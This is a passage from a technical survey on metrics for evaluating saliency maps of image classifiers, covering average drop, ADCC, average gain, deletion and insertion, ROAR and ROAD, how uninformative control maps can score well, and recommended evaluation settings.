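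1. For a layer with $N_l$ feature maps, give every feature map the same grid of weights, with $1/N_l$ in each cell and 0 in the top-left one.
2. Combine them into a map that is 1 everywhere except at the top-left pixel, where it is 0.
3. Multiply the photograph by this map, which blacks out one corner pixel and leaves the rest unchanged.
4. Feed the result to the network and compute the scores as usual.

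Fake-CAM's weights add up to 1, but a CAM method multiplies them by the feature maps before adding, which would give the average feature map rather than a constant map. Anyone re-implementing Fake-CAM should write the constant map directly.

On VGG-16 and all 50,000 validation images, Fake-CAM has an average drop of 0.15% and an increase of 45.51%. The best real method tested, Score-CAM, has an increase of 24.75%, and Grad-CAM has 5.92%.

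The drop is low because a masked image almost identical to the original makes $O_i$ almost equal to $Y_i$, which brings the formula's numerator close to zero. The formula has no term for how much of the image the map hides, so hiding nothing is the safest way to lower the average drop.

The high increase depends on the black pixel. With a map of all ones, $O_i$ would equal $Y_i$, and the increase would be 0% because no confidence would rise. Blacking out one pixel shifts the confidence slightly up or down, and every upward shift counts as a full increase. Suppose the confidences of the three example images change from 0.80, 0.50 and 0.90 to 0.799, 0.501 and 0.899. The average drop is then 0.08%, but the increase is 33.3%, the same as for the real map that raised the second image's confidence to 0.60.

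The black pixel also prevents a division by zero during min–max rescaling, which divides by the map's range. A constant map has a range of zero. With one pixel at 0 and the others at 1, the range is 1, so rescaling leaves the map unchanged.

Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beats the real methods on both average drop and increase for all six networks they tested. Their table supports this for average drop, but Score-CAM has a higher increase than Fake-CAM on ResNet-101 (47.93% against 43.98%) and ResNeXt-101 (47.70% against 42.43%). A real method can hardly beat Fake-CAM on average drop, because Fake-CAM's is already close to zero.

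Fake-CAM is an extreme case, but the same weakness affects comparisons between real methods. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ maps average 44% of the maximum value and Grad-CAM maps average 22%, so Grad-CAM++ leaves the photograph about twice as bright. This probably explains part of its lower drop (12.82% against 32.99%). Brightness isn't the only factor, because with VGG-16, Score-CAM's maps are darker on average than those of Grad-CAM++ (20% against 26%) and still have a lower drop.

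Wang and colleagues mute half the pixels, which partly solves this problem because no method can then show the whole image. Fake-CAM would also lose half the image, and since nearly all its pixels are tied, which half remained would depend on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. But a map that highlights the image centre could probably still score well, because ILSVRC2012 objects tend to be large and central. Neither Wang and colleagues' results nor those in *Shap-CAM* include such a control.

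### ADCC

Poppi and colleagues proposed combining average drop with two other measurements. The first, coherency, tests whether a method gives the same map again when it receives the masked image. With $\rho$ for the correlation between the two maps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

$$\text{Coherency}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \rho\big(L^c(x \odot L^c(x)),\; L^c(x)\big)\Big)$$

The second, complexity, is the mean value of the map over its $P$ pixels, so that a map which leaves less of the image visible has lower complexity:

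$$\text{Complexity}(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i,j} L^c_{ij}(x)$$

Average DCC, or ADCC, is the harmonic mean of coherency, low complexity and low drop, with each quantity written as a fraction:

$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{Average drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, one minus complexity, and one minus average drop. It is close to zero if any of the three is, so high coherency and a low average drop can't make up for a map that covers the whole image. Score-CAM on VGG-16 has a coherency of 93.83%, a complexity of 20.27% and an average drop of 26.13%, which gives components of 0.9383, 0.7973 and 0.7387 and an ADCC of 81.66%. Fake-CAM sets all but one of the map's 50,176 pixels to 1, so its complexity component is about 0.00002 and its ADCC is about 0.006%, which the published table rounds to 0.01%.

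ADCC therefore excludes Fake-CAM, but it also makes the real methods harder to separate. On ResNet-50, their average drops range from 8.61% to 32.99%, while their ADCC scores range only from 75.27% to 78.14%. Grad-CAM's lower complexity almost offsets its larger drop. On the two ResNeXt networks, Grad-CAM has the best ADCC despite having the largest drop. Whether it should rank first depends on how much confidence one is willing to lose for a smaller map, and the formula's equal weights have no particular justification.

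Domeniconi and colleagues found a simple way to game ADCC. Their HalfCAM map is 0.5 everywhere, except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. They scored it on 1,000 random ImageNet images with ResNet-18, VGG-11 and the newer Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny. Its average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real saliency methods.

Arithmetic shows why. HalfCAM ignores its input, so it produces the same map for the masked image and has a coherency of 100%. Its complexity is 50%. If the network recognises the dimmed photograph with no loss of confidence, the ADCC is

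$$3\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{0.5} + \frac{1}{1}\right)^{-1} = 75\%$$

With an average drop of 20%, the ADCC would still be 71%. Grad-CAM on VGG-16 scored 53.52% in Poppi and colleagues' table. A darker constant map might score even higher. If a network kept 90% of its confidence with the photograph at 30% brightness, the ADCC would be 85%, higher than any result in that table.

Average drop is the weak component of the combined score, because a network can often recognise a uniformly dimmed photograph. Domeniconi and colleagues replaced it with a score based on removing pixels in order of importance, and called the new combination ARCC. HalfCAM, a map of random values and a map much like Fake-CAM all scored low on ARCC. In tests on images with known answers, average drop agreed less with the quality of the maps than the other scores did.

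Even with this replacement, coherency still gives 100% to any map that is the same for every image, however uninformative. A method that responds faithfully to the network may get less, because hiding part of a photograph can change which parts the network uses. The definition of coherency also varies. Domeniconi and colleagues and *JAFAR* (2025), a paper on enlarging feature maps that still reports ADCC, print the correlation without rescaling it. A correlation of 0.4 then gives a coherency of 0.4 instead of 0.7, so ADCC values from different papers may not be comparable.

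### Average gain

Zhang, Torres and colleagues kept average drop and added a score for how much confidence rises. Average gain divides each rise by the largest rise possible:

$$\text{Average gain} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\; O_i - Y_i)}{1 - Y_i}$$

In the three-image example, confidence rises only for the second image. It goes from 0.50 to 0.60, which is 20% of the possible rise of 0.50, so the average gain is (0 + 20 + 0)/3 = 6.7%. In the Fake-CAM example, the second image rises from 0.50 to 0.501, a gain of 0.2%, and the average gain is 0.07%. Increase in confidence is 33.3% in both examples, but average gain is 100 times larger in the first.

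The published results show the same contrast. The table gives Zhang, Torres and colleagues' percentages on the ImageNet validation set for VGG-16 and the vision transformer ViT-B.

| Method | VGG-16 drop | VGG-16 gain | VGG-16 increase | ViT-B drop | ViT-B gain | ViT-B increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM (control) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 42.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 48.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.2 | 14.7 | 40.6 | 69.4 | 2.5 | 12.4 |
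| Grad-CAM++ | 17.1 | 10.2 | 33.4 | 86.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Score-CAM | 13.5 | 15.6 | 41.7 | 32.0 | 6.2 | 33.0 |
| Layer-CAM | 48.9 | 3.1 | 13.5 | 82.0 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Extremal perturbations | 43.0 | 7.1 | 20.5 | 28.8 | 6.2 | 24.4 |
| Opti-CAM | 1.3 | 71.2 | 92.7 | 0.6 | 18.0 | 90.1 |

On VGG-16, every real method has a higher average gain than Fake-CAM, a control that shows the network nearly the whole photograph. On ViT-B, Layer-CAM's average gain of 0.2% is no higher than Fake-CAM's, so by this score its maps are no better than the control there.

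In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prefer average gain to the two older scores because it detects Fake-CAM. They tested several concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts such as "horn" and then use those to predict the class. On RIVAL-10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes, Grad-CAM maps for one such model, built on ResNet-50, scored very well on average drop (0.63%) and increase (46.17%), but their average gain was only 0.65%. Fake-CAM has similar scores on an ordinary ResNet-50 (0.8%, 46.0% and 1.6%). Either the Grad-CAM maps hid very little, or the model's confidence hardly depended on what they hid.

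Average gain is sensitive to small changes in confidence on images where the network is already almost certain. A rise from 0.99 to 0.995 counts as a 50% gain, more than a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. A few such images can therefore have a large effect on the average, just as images with very low confidence can distort average drop.

Whether a gain in confidence indicates faithfulness is also debatable. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, a map that hides the cat may raise the confidence in "dog" from 0.50 to 0.95. That map correctly identifies the evidence for "dog" but leaves out the cat, which made the network unsure. This omission is a flaw if the map is meant to explain the network's confidence on the full image, but not if it is meant to show only the evidence for a class.

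### Optimising the masked score

Opti-CAM's results are far better than those of the other real methods in the table, and its design makes this unsurprising. Zhang, Torres and colleagues choose the weights of the feature maps separately for each photograph, to make the class score of the masked image as high as possible:

$$u^* = \arg\max_{u}\; S^c\big(x \odot \mathrm{rescale}(L(u))\big), \qquad L(u) = \sum_k \mathrm{softmax}(u)_k\, A^k$$

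The procedure starts with a set of weights and uses them to build the map. It enlarges and rescales the map, multiplies the photograph by it, and passes the result through the network. It then computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the weights, adjusts the weights to raise the score, and repeats.

Opti-CAM maximises the masked image's class score before softmax. Average drop and average gain then measure the same network's confidence on the same photograph, with the same kind of masking. A high class score doesn't guarantee high confidence, but the two usually go together, so Opti-CAM's average drop of 1.3% mainly shows that the optimisation succeeded.

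Other methods do this to a lesser degree. Score-CAM, for example, uses masked-image scores to choose its weights. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) applies the idea more generally, using a chosen evaluation score as a guide when constructing the weights.

Zhang, Torres and colleagues could reply that maximising the masked score is a reasonable definition of an explanation. If the question is which region would be enough for the network to recognise a dog, searching for that region answers it directly. Extremal perturbations are based on the same reasoning. Opti-CAM also can't draw arbitrary patterns, because it has to combine the network's feature maps using positive weights that add up to one.

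This restriction still leaves Opti-CAM a great deal of freedom to fit each photograph. At VGG-16's last convolutional layer, it adjusts 512 weights to produce a map of 196 cells. With ResNet-50, it adjusts 2,048 weights for 49 cells. It can't produce every possible map, because the weights can't be negative.

The results for extremal perturbations suggest that matching the test's masking conditions matters more than optimisation itself. That method also optimises a masked score, but it blurs the hidden region and fixes the mask's area. Under Zhang, Torres and colleagues' masking, its average drop on VGG-16 is 43.0%, the second worst in the table. Opti-CAM scores about thirty times better, but it searched under nearly the same conditions as the test, and extremal perturbations did not. The gap is therefore poor evidence that Opti-CAM explains VGG-16 thirty times better.

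Zhang, Torres and colleagues themselves describe Opti-CAM's maps as more spread out, and rate its deletion and insertion scores as poor. Showing more of the image helps lower the average drop, but it can't explain the average gain of 71.2%, since Fake-CAM shows almost the whole image and gains 0.6%. For 92.7% of the photographs, Opti-CAM found a mask that made VGG-16 more confident than it was on the original image. The maps thus show how to make the network more confident, which is different from showing what it relied on when it processed the whole photograph.

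Another experiment by Zhang, Torres and colleagues shows where this extra confidence comes from. They split each map into the parts inside and outside the annotators' box for the object, and scored the two parts separately with VGG-16. The table gives the average drops in per cent.

| Map | Whole map | Only the part inside the box | Only the part outside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM (control) | 0.5 | 67.2 | 44.1 |
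| Grad-CAM | 15.0 | 72.6 | 52.1 |
| Score-CAM | 12.5 | 71.5 | 50.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 1.4 | 62.5 | 34.8 |

For every method, the network's confidence drops less when it is given only the part of the map outside the box. The control row shows that this has little to do with the maps. Blacking out everything except the object's box lowers confidence by 67.2%, while blacking out just the box lowers it by only 44.0%. Zhang, Torres and colleagues conclude that the network uses context as well as the object, and that good localisation and a good masked score don't necessarily go together.

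VGG-16 probably uses context, but the experiment doesn't show how much. A photograph reduced to a rectangle on a black background looks unlike anything in the training set, and the network may lose confidence because of the black area or the sharp edges. The same doubt applies to all scores based on masked images. One could test Opti-CAM directly by taking its finished maps and blurring the hidden regions instead of darkening them. If the average drop stayed near 1%, the highlighted regions would be enough to maintain the network's confidence under either kind of masking. If it rose to Grad-CAM's level, most of Opti-CAM's advantage would come from optimising for one particular way of hiding pixels.

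## Removing and restoring pixels in order of importance

Average drop depends on how bright a map leaves the photograph. The deletion and insertion scores avoid this problem because they use only the order of the map's values, so doubling every value or taking its square root changes neither score. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both scores alongside RISE. Deletion removes pixels from the most to the least important and tracks how fast the network's confidence falls. Insertion restores pixels in the same order to a blurred copy of the image and tracks how fast confidence rises.

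### The two algorithms

To compute the deletion score:

1. Feed the full image to the network and record its confidence in the target class.
2. Sort the pixels by their saliency values, highest first.
3. Replace the next $N$ pixels with the fill value and record the confidence again.
4. Repeat step 3 until no original pixels are left.
5. Plot confidence against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve. A low area is good.

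To compute the insertion score:

1. Blur the image heavily and record the network's confidence in the target class.
2. Sort the pixels as before.
3. Put the next $N$ original pixels back into the blurred copy and record the confidence again.
4. Repeat step 3 until the copy matches the original image.
5. Compute the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction restored. A high area is good.

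The number $N$ sets the step size. Suppose each step removes a quarter of the pixels, and two maps of the same photograph give these confidences:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better ordering | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Poorer ordering | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.54 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the better ordering an area of

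$$0.25 \times \left(\frac{0.9}{2} + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + \frac{0}{2}\right) = 0.3125$$

Schinagl and colleagues define the area slightly differently, as the average confidence after each removal, which leaves out the intact photograph. By that definition, the two areas are 0.20 and 0.43. The two definitions differ by the same amount for every map, because removal always starts from the same photograph and ends with the same blank image. The difference therefore can't change a ranking, but it makes figures from different papers hard to compare when pixels are removed in only a few steps. With 20 steps instead of four, it shrinks from 0.11 to about 0.02.

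Coarse steps also hide differences between good maps. If removing the top 5% of pixels ranked by one map destroys the network's confidence, but it takes the top 25% ranked by another, a test with steps of 25% gives both maps the same score.

### The RISE results on ImageNet

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with three other methods on the ImageNet validation images, using each method to explain the network's most probable class. The sliding window method covers one 64-pixel square after another and records the effect on the network. LIME hides random sets of superpixels and fits a simple linear model to the resulting confidences.

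| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

RISE leads in all four columns. Its smallest lead, 0.0034 over LIME for deletion on VGG-16, is only a little larger than the standard deviation of RISE's score over three runs (0.0025). The test also suits RISE because RISE builds its maps from the same confidence that the test measures.

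Petsiuk and colleagues write that the scores are better for ResNet-50 because it is the better classifier. The insertion scores are better on ResNet-50, but all four deletion scores are better on VGG-16. A network whose confidence drops easily tends to have a small area under both curves, which improves its deletion score and worsens its insertion score. Neither score can therefore show that one network's maps are more faithful than another's.

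### A constant for deletion and a blur for insertion

The fill value should remove information without adding any. Petsiuk and colleagues found that no single fill does this well for both the deletion and insertion scores. If insertion starts from a plain grey canvas and the first restored region is oval, the network may classify the image as a balloon. Starting from a blurred copy reduces this risk because the restored regions have no sharp edges around them. It also raised the insertion scores of every method tested.

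For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues replace pixels with a constant instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can usually fill in the missing detail in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the coarse colours that remain.

Petsiuk and colleagues' algorithm sets the pixels to zero, which makes them black if done before the usual colour correction and grey if done after it. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) uses Petsiuk and colleagues' code and describes the fill as mid-grey, so the pixels are probably set to zero after the correction.

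The starting canvas may explain why two papers report very different insertion scores for Grad-CAM on VGG-16. Petsiuk and colleagues report 0.61, while Poppi and colleagues report 0.20. Their deletion scores are almost identical, at 0.109 and 0.111. Poppi and colleagues don't state their fill values, but using a constant canvas for insertion would lower the insertion score and leave the deletion score unchanged.

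### Good scores for uninformative maps

Poppi and colleagues found that on VGG-16, Fake-CAM, which is the same for every image, has an insertion score of 35.70%, compared with 19.56% for Grad-CAM. It also scores higher than two of the other four real methods they tested. Since all but one of Fake-CAM's pixels are tied, their order depends on the sorting software. For example, if the software keeps tied pixels in reading order, the test restores the photograph row by row.

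Fake-CAM does poorly on deletion, where lower is better. It scores 32.87% on VGG-16, about three times as high as the real methods, which range from 8.82% to 11.59%. On the other five networks, Grad-CAM beats Fake-CAM on both insertion and deletion. Fake-CAM is thus a much smaller problem here than for average drop, but reporting only insertion on VGG-16 would have ranked a meaningless map above Grad-CAM.

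Elliott and colleagues included a more competitive control, the difference between the photograph and a blurred copy of it. This map highlights edges and fine texture and contains no information about the network. They scored it on 5,000 ImageNet validation images using VGG-19 with batch normalisation.

Their own method starts from an adversarial perturbation, a tiny change to the image that alters the network's prediction. It penalizes changes to the activations in the network's middle layers, and the map shows how much each pixel had to change. The table includes several versions of this map, blurred by different amounts.

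| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Elliott and colleagues, no blur | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Elliott and colleagues, blur of 1 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Elliott and colleagues, blur of 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Elliott and colleagues, blur of 5 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial perturbation without the penalty, no blur | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.12 | 0.65 |
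| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Deconvolution | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Image minus its blurred copy (control) | 0.14 | 0.59 |

The control beats the gradient and deconvolution on both scores. These scores therefore provide no evidence that either method reflects the network, though they don't prove that the methods ignore it.

Blurring a saliency map improves its insertion score and worsens its deletion score, even though it adds no information. This is probably because scattered pixels do better on deletion and compact regions do better on insertion. Removing scattered pixels damages texture all over the object, so confidence falls quickly. Restoring them produces specks on a blurred image, which are hard to recognise, while restoring a compact region might bring back a whole face or wheel. The adversarial perturbation without the penalty is an extreme case, with a better deletion score than Grad-CAM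 but the worst insertion score in the table.

Researchers often subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get one number. For Elliott and colleagues' map, this difference rises from 0.47 without a blur to 0.52 with the lightest blur, so subtracting doesn't cancel the effect of smoothing.

### Images unlike anything in the training set

When the model's confidence drops sharply on a half-erased image, the cause may be the missing evidence or the image's strange appearance. This ambiguity, which also affects masked images, is the most serious objection to both scores.

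Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses because altered images look unlike the ones it was trained on. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore contained enough information for most of the original accuracy, and lost information can explain at most about 13 points of the original network's 76-point fall.

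They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as though the informative features were being removed first. With retraining, accuracy stayed flat until 75% of the features were gone, when they began removing the informative ones.

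### ROAR

Hooker and colleagues turned this retraining into a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each saliency method, they compute a map for every training and test image. They replace the top-ranked 10% of each image's pixels with the average colour, train a new network from random weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If a method ranks pixels well, accuracy should fall sharply.

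On ImageNet, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Hooker and colleagues found the same on two smaller datasets, one of food and one of birds. The result is surprising because these methods produce recognisable outlines of the object. One explanation is that neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a new network can recover much of the information in the removed pixels when they are thinly scattered.

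They also tested three ways of combining 15 maps, each computed after adding random noise to the image. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps, did worse than a single map. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both did far better than random. This may be partly because squaring and taking the variance discard the sign of each value, so they rank pixels by the size of their effect in either direction.

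### Objections to ROAR

ROAR scores a map using retrained networks rather than the network the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020), which introduces a method for explaining why a network chose one class over another, points out that ROAR therefore reveals more about the key features of the dataset than about a particular model. For the network that recognises cows by the grass, a faithful map ranks the grass first. ROAR then erases the grass and trains a new network, which learns to recognise the cow instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful map gets a poor score.

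Hooker and colleagues accept that the networks differ and that redundant features can delay the fall in accuracy. They argue that when accuracy does drop, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This is plausible if the original network uses most of the available evidence, but much less so if it relies on a shortcut, and researchers often draw saliency maps to find shortcuts.

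ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels at five levels of removal and trained five networks for each combination, for a total of 450 training runs on ImageNet alone. To limit computation, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) restricted its ROAR experiment to CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. In that experiment, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better than the paper's own method, apparently because their maps are smoother. The paper's method performed about as well as those two once its maps were smoothed.

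Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this effect of smoothing directly. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which implies that an operation using only the map, and not the network or the image, cannot add information about the network. Any improvement in the ROAR score after such an operation must therefore be due to something other than added information about the network.

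The proof that this can happen uses an image of two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, whose label is the value of the first pixel. If half the maps rank the first pixel on top and half rank the second, depending on the model, ROAR removes the second pixel half the time, which leaves the label readable. If every map is replaced with one that always ranks the first pixel on top, ROAR always removes the pixel that determines the label and gives the best possible score, although the new map contains no information about the model.

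Song and colleagues tested whether ordinary maps behave this way on CIFAR-10, a dataset of house numbers, and a dataset of 200 bird species. They compared each original map with a blurred version and with one that replaced every value with the largest value nearby. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and using the largest nearby value improved it in 74. These counts include very small differences, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, were inconclusive.

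The shape of the removed region can greatly affect accuracy, even when the region is chosen at random. On the bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left retrained networks with 71.0% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle that covered half the image left them with 28.2%. Neither mask was based on the network, so a saliency method that marks compact regions could beat ROAR's usual control of random pixels without containing any information about the model.

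Song and colleagues did not test on ImageNet, but its photographs have the same redundancy between neighbouring pixels, so the bias probably exists there too. The bias also makes Hooker and colleagues' result harder to interpret, because the gradient's failure to beat random pixels might partly reflect the speckled shape of its maps.

### ROAD

Retraining can also penalise a precise map when the removed pixels are filled with a constant value. If a map outlines a bird precisely, removing the top-ranked pixels leaves a bird-shaped grey hole. A retrained network can learn to recognise the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores poorly.

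ROAD ("remove and debias") replaces the constant with an estimate from the surrounding pixels, using a method called noisy linear imputation. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours. Some neighbours may also be missing, so the software solves a set of linear equations for all the missing pixels at once. For example, if a row of four pixels has 10 and 40 at its ends, and each of the two missing pixels must equal the average of the pixels beside it, the solution is 20 and 30. The software then adds a little random noise to make the filled region harder to distinguish from the rest of the photograph.

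The filled images are closer to those the original network was trained on, so ROAD skips retraining. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced ROAD and ranked eight saliency methods with and without retraining, using this fill both times. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.84 when removing the most important pixels first and 0.94 when removing the least important first, where 1 means identical orders. ROAD therefore keeps most of ROAR's ranking with a small fraction of the computation, and it tests the maps on the network they are meant to explain.

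ROAD doesn't remove the advantage of smooth maps. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than with ROAR. An average of the surroundings is a good replacement for a scattered pixel, whose neighbours are still there, but a poor one in the middle of a large hole. Removing a compact region therefore still destroys more information than removing scattered pixels.

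### Scores that use the size of the values

None of these tests measures whether a heatmap's values are proportional to each region's effect on the network's confidence. Suppose an image has three regions, and removing each one lowers the confidence by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. One map gives them the values 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Deletion gives both maps the same score because they rank the regions in the same order, but someone looking at the second map would think that the first two regions mattered about equally.

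*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) describes a score called faithfulness that detects this. The score is the correlation between the features' importance values and the effects on the model of removing the features one at a time. In the example, the first map scores 1 and the second scores 0.74. For photographs, the features would have to be regions, because removing one pixel has almost no effect. The choice of regions can also change the result.

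A newer score, MAS, builds the size of the map's values into the deletion and insertion curves. Schinagl and colleagues describe it as weighting each removal by these values instead of using only their rank. With such scores, unlike those based only on rank, rescaling a map or taking its square root to make faint regions visible can change its result, so a comparison must use the same rescaling for every method.

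### A method trained on the scores

Schinagl and colleagues published AHA, the network they trained on deletion and insertion, in April 2026. Training it is difficult because these scores depend on sorting the map values. A small change to one value usually doesn't change their order or the score, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate how to improve the map.

They therefore use a soft version of sorting, which can split a region's rank between places, for example 70% first and 30% second. When the test removes the top region, it fades this one by 70% instead of erasing it. The score then changes smoothly with the map, and training can lower the deletion area and raise the insertion area at the same time.

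During training, AHA ranks grid squares instead of single pixels. Schinagl and colleagues chose this because a network rewarded for ranking single pixels could learn to exploit weaknesses of the classifier, much as an adversarial perturbation does. They also vary the size and position of the grid at random and penalise isolated peaks. They acknowledge through these sensible precautions that the scores themselves can reward exploiting the classifier instead of finding the pixels that matter.

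The table compares AHA with three other transformer methods, ViT-CX, TIS and MDA, on ViT-B/16. Each figure is a difference between two areas, so higher is better. The first column averages over black, grey and blurred fills. The other columns use 5,000 images that the network classifies with high confidence. The second column uses black for deletion and a blur for insertion.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion, 50,000 images | Insertion minus deletion, 5,000 images | ROAD | MAS |
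|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | 0.396 | 0.486 | 0.463 | 0.174 |
| TIS | 0.496 | 0.565 | 0.543 | 0.230 |
| MDA | 0.456 | 0.624 | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| AHA | 0.473 | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.471 |

TIS scores best in the first column, AHA in the second and third, and MDA in the last. The first two columns are supposed to measure the same thing, but TIS falls from first place to third when the images and fills change. Changing only the fill can also reverse a ranking. On the full validation set, MDA has a higher insertion score than AHA with a black fill (0.577 against 0.569) but a lower one with a blur (0.656 against 0.666).

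AHA's strong ROAD result is better evidence than its insertion and deletion scores, because AHA never trained with the fill that ROAD uses to replace removed pixels. But ROAD still removes pixels in order of importance, so it has much in common with the insertion and deletion tests.

Schinagl and colleagues also took an AHA network trained to explain ViT-B/32 and used its maps, unchanged, to explain ViT-B/16. On correctly classified images, the difference between insertion and deletion was 0.650, higher than the 0.624 for MDA, which tunes each map on ViT-B/16 itself. Schinagl and colleagues expected some transfer because accurate classifiers tend to rely on similar parts of the object. That may be right, but it also means that a map can score very well without using any information from the network it is supposed to explain. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a map has captured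 anything peculiar to one network, such as a shortcut.

### The 2026 study of breast scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) examines how much the fill for removed patches matters in breast MRI scans rather than ordinary photographs. The classifier, which includes a vision transformer, labels each scan as no lesion, benign or malignant. Poolpol et al. scored seven kinds of saliency map on 116 test scans, removing 5% of the patches at a time.

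They tried four ways of removing a patch. Three replace it with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from using the patch, so it needs no fill. The table gives deletion areas for a random order and for three of the methods.

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (control) | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
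| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

All three methods are clearly better than a random order with attention masking, but none is distinguishable from random with the black fill. A bad fill can therefore make good maps look worthless. The evidence is weaker for Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the fill. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients, take the top two places in every column. Their order changes, but the differences between them are smaller than the 95% confidence intervals, which extend about 0.02 either side for most of these figures.

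This failure probably doesn't carry over to ImageNet. The "black" in the study was ten standard deviations below the average brightness, far outside anything in the scans. Black in an ImageNet photograph is only about two standard deviations below the average colour, and real photographs contain plenty of it. With a black fill on ImageNet, Schinagl and colleagues' deletion scores for ViT-B/16 range from 0.12 for AHA to 0.25 for Grad-CAM, so the methods remain well separated. But they didn't score a random order, so we can't tell from their results how far the worst methods are from chance.

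Attention masking carries over to ImageNet transformers and removes the need to choose a fill colour. It has no direct equivalent for VGG-16 or ResNet-50, which need a value at every pixel. A transformer trained only on complete images may also produce odd outputs when patches are missing, so attention masking reduces the problem of unfamiliar images but may not eliminate it.

The study's comparison of class-specific and general maps is also relevant to ImageNet. Averaging the Grad-CAM maps for all three classes raised the deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random order's 0.512. Plain attention maps are the same for every target class, so a test that compares them with Grad-CAM partly measures whether a method's map depends on the target class. Poolpol and colleagues make this visible by reporting the two kinds separately.

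### Recommended settings

- **Step size:** remove 1% of the pixels at a time and join the points with straight lines. Good maps destroy most of the confidence early, and coarse steps miss the difference between them. For 2,000 images, both scores and three fills, this takes 1.2 million forward passes per method, or 20 minutes at 1,000 images a second.
- **Fill values:** use the average colour, a blur and noisy linear imputation, and report each separately, since an average over fills would hide reversals like the one between MDA and AHA. For transformers, add attention masking.
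- **Controls:** score random pixels, random rectangles and the difference between the image and its blurred copy. Random pixels alone are too easy to beat for any method that marks compact regions.
- **Smoothing:** score every map both as the method produces it and after the same blur. If a method's lead disappears after blurring, the lead came from the shape of its maps.
- **Both scores:** report deletion and insertion separately, because a speckled map can do well on one and badly on the other, and their difference conceals this.
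- **Ties:** break them at random with a published seed. Otherwise the order of tied pixels depends on the sorting software, as it does for Fake-CAM.
- **Retraining:** use ROAR only to ask which pixels carry information about the labels in a dataset. For questions about an existing network, ROAD is cheaper and tests the right one.
- **Size of the values:** add a score such as MAS if people will read the heatmap's colours as amounts, and state how the maps were rescaled.
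- **Methods trained on the scores:** mark them in the table and judge them mainly by other tests, since a good result on the score they trained for is expected.

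## Testing maps where the right answer is known

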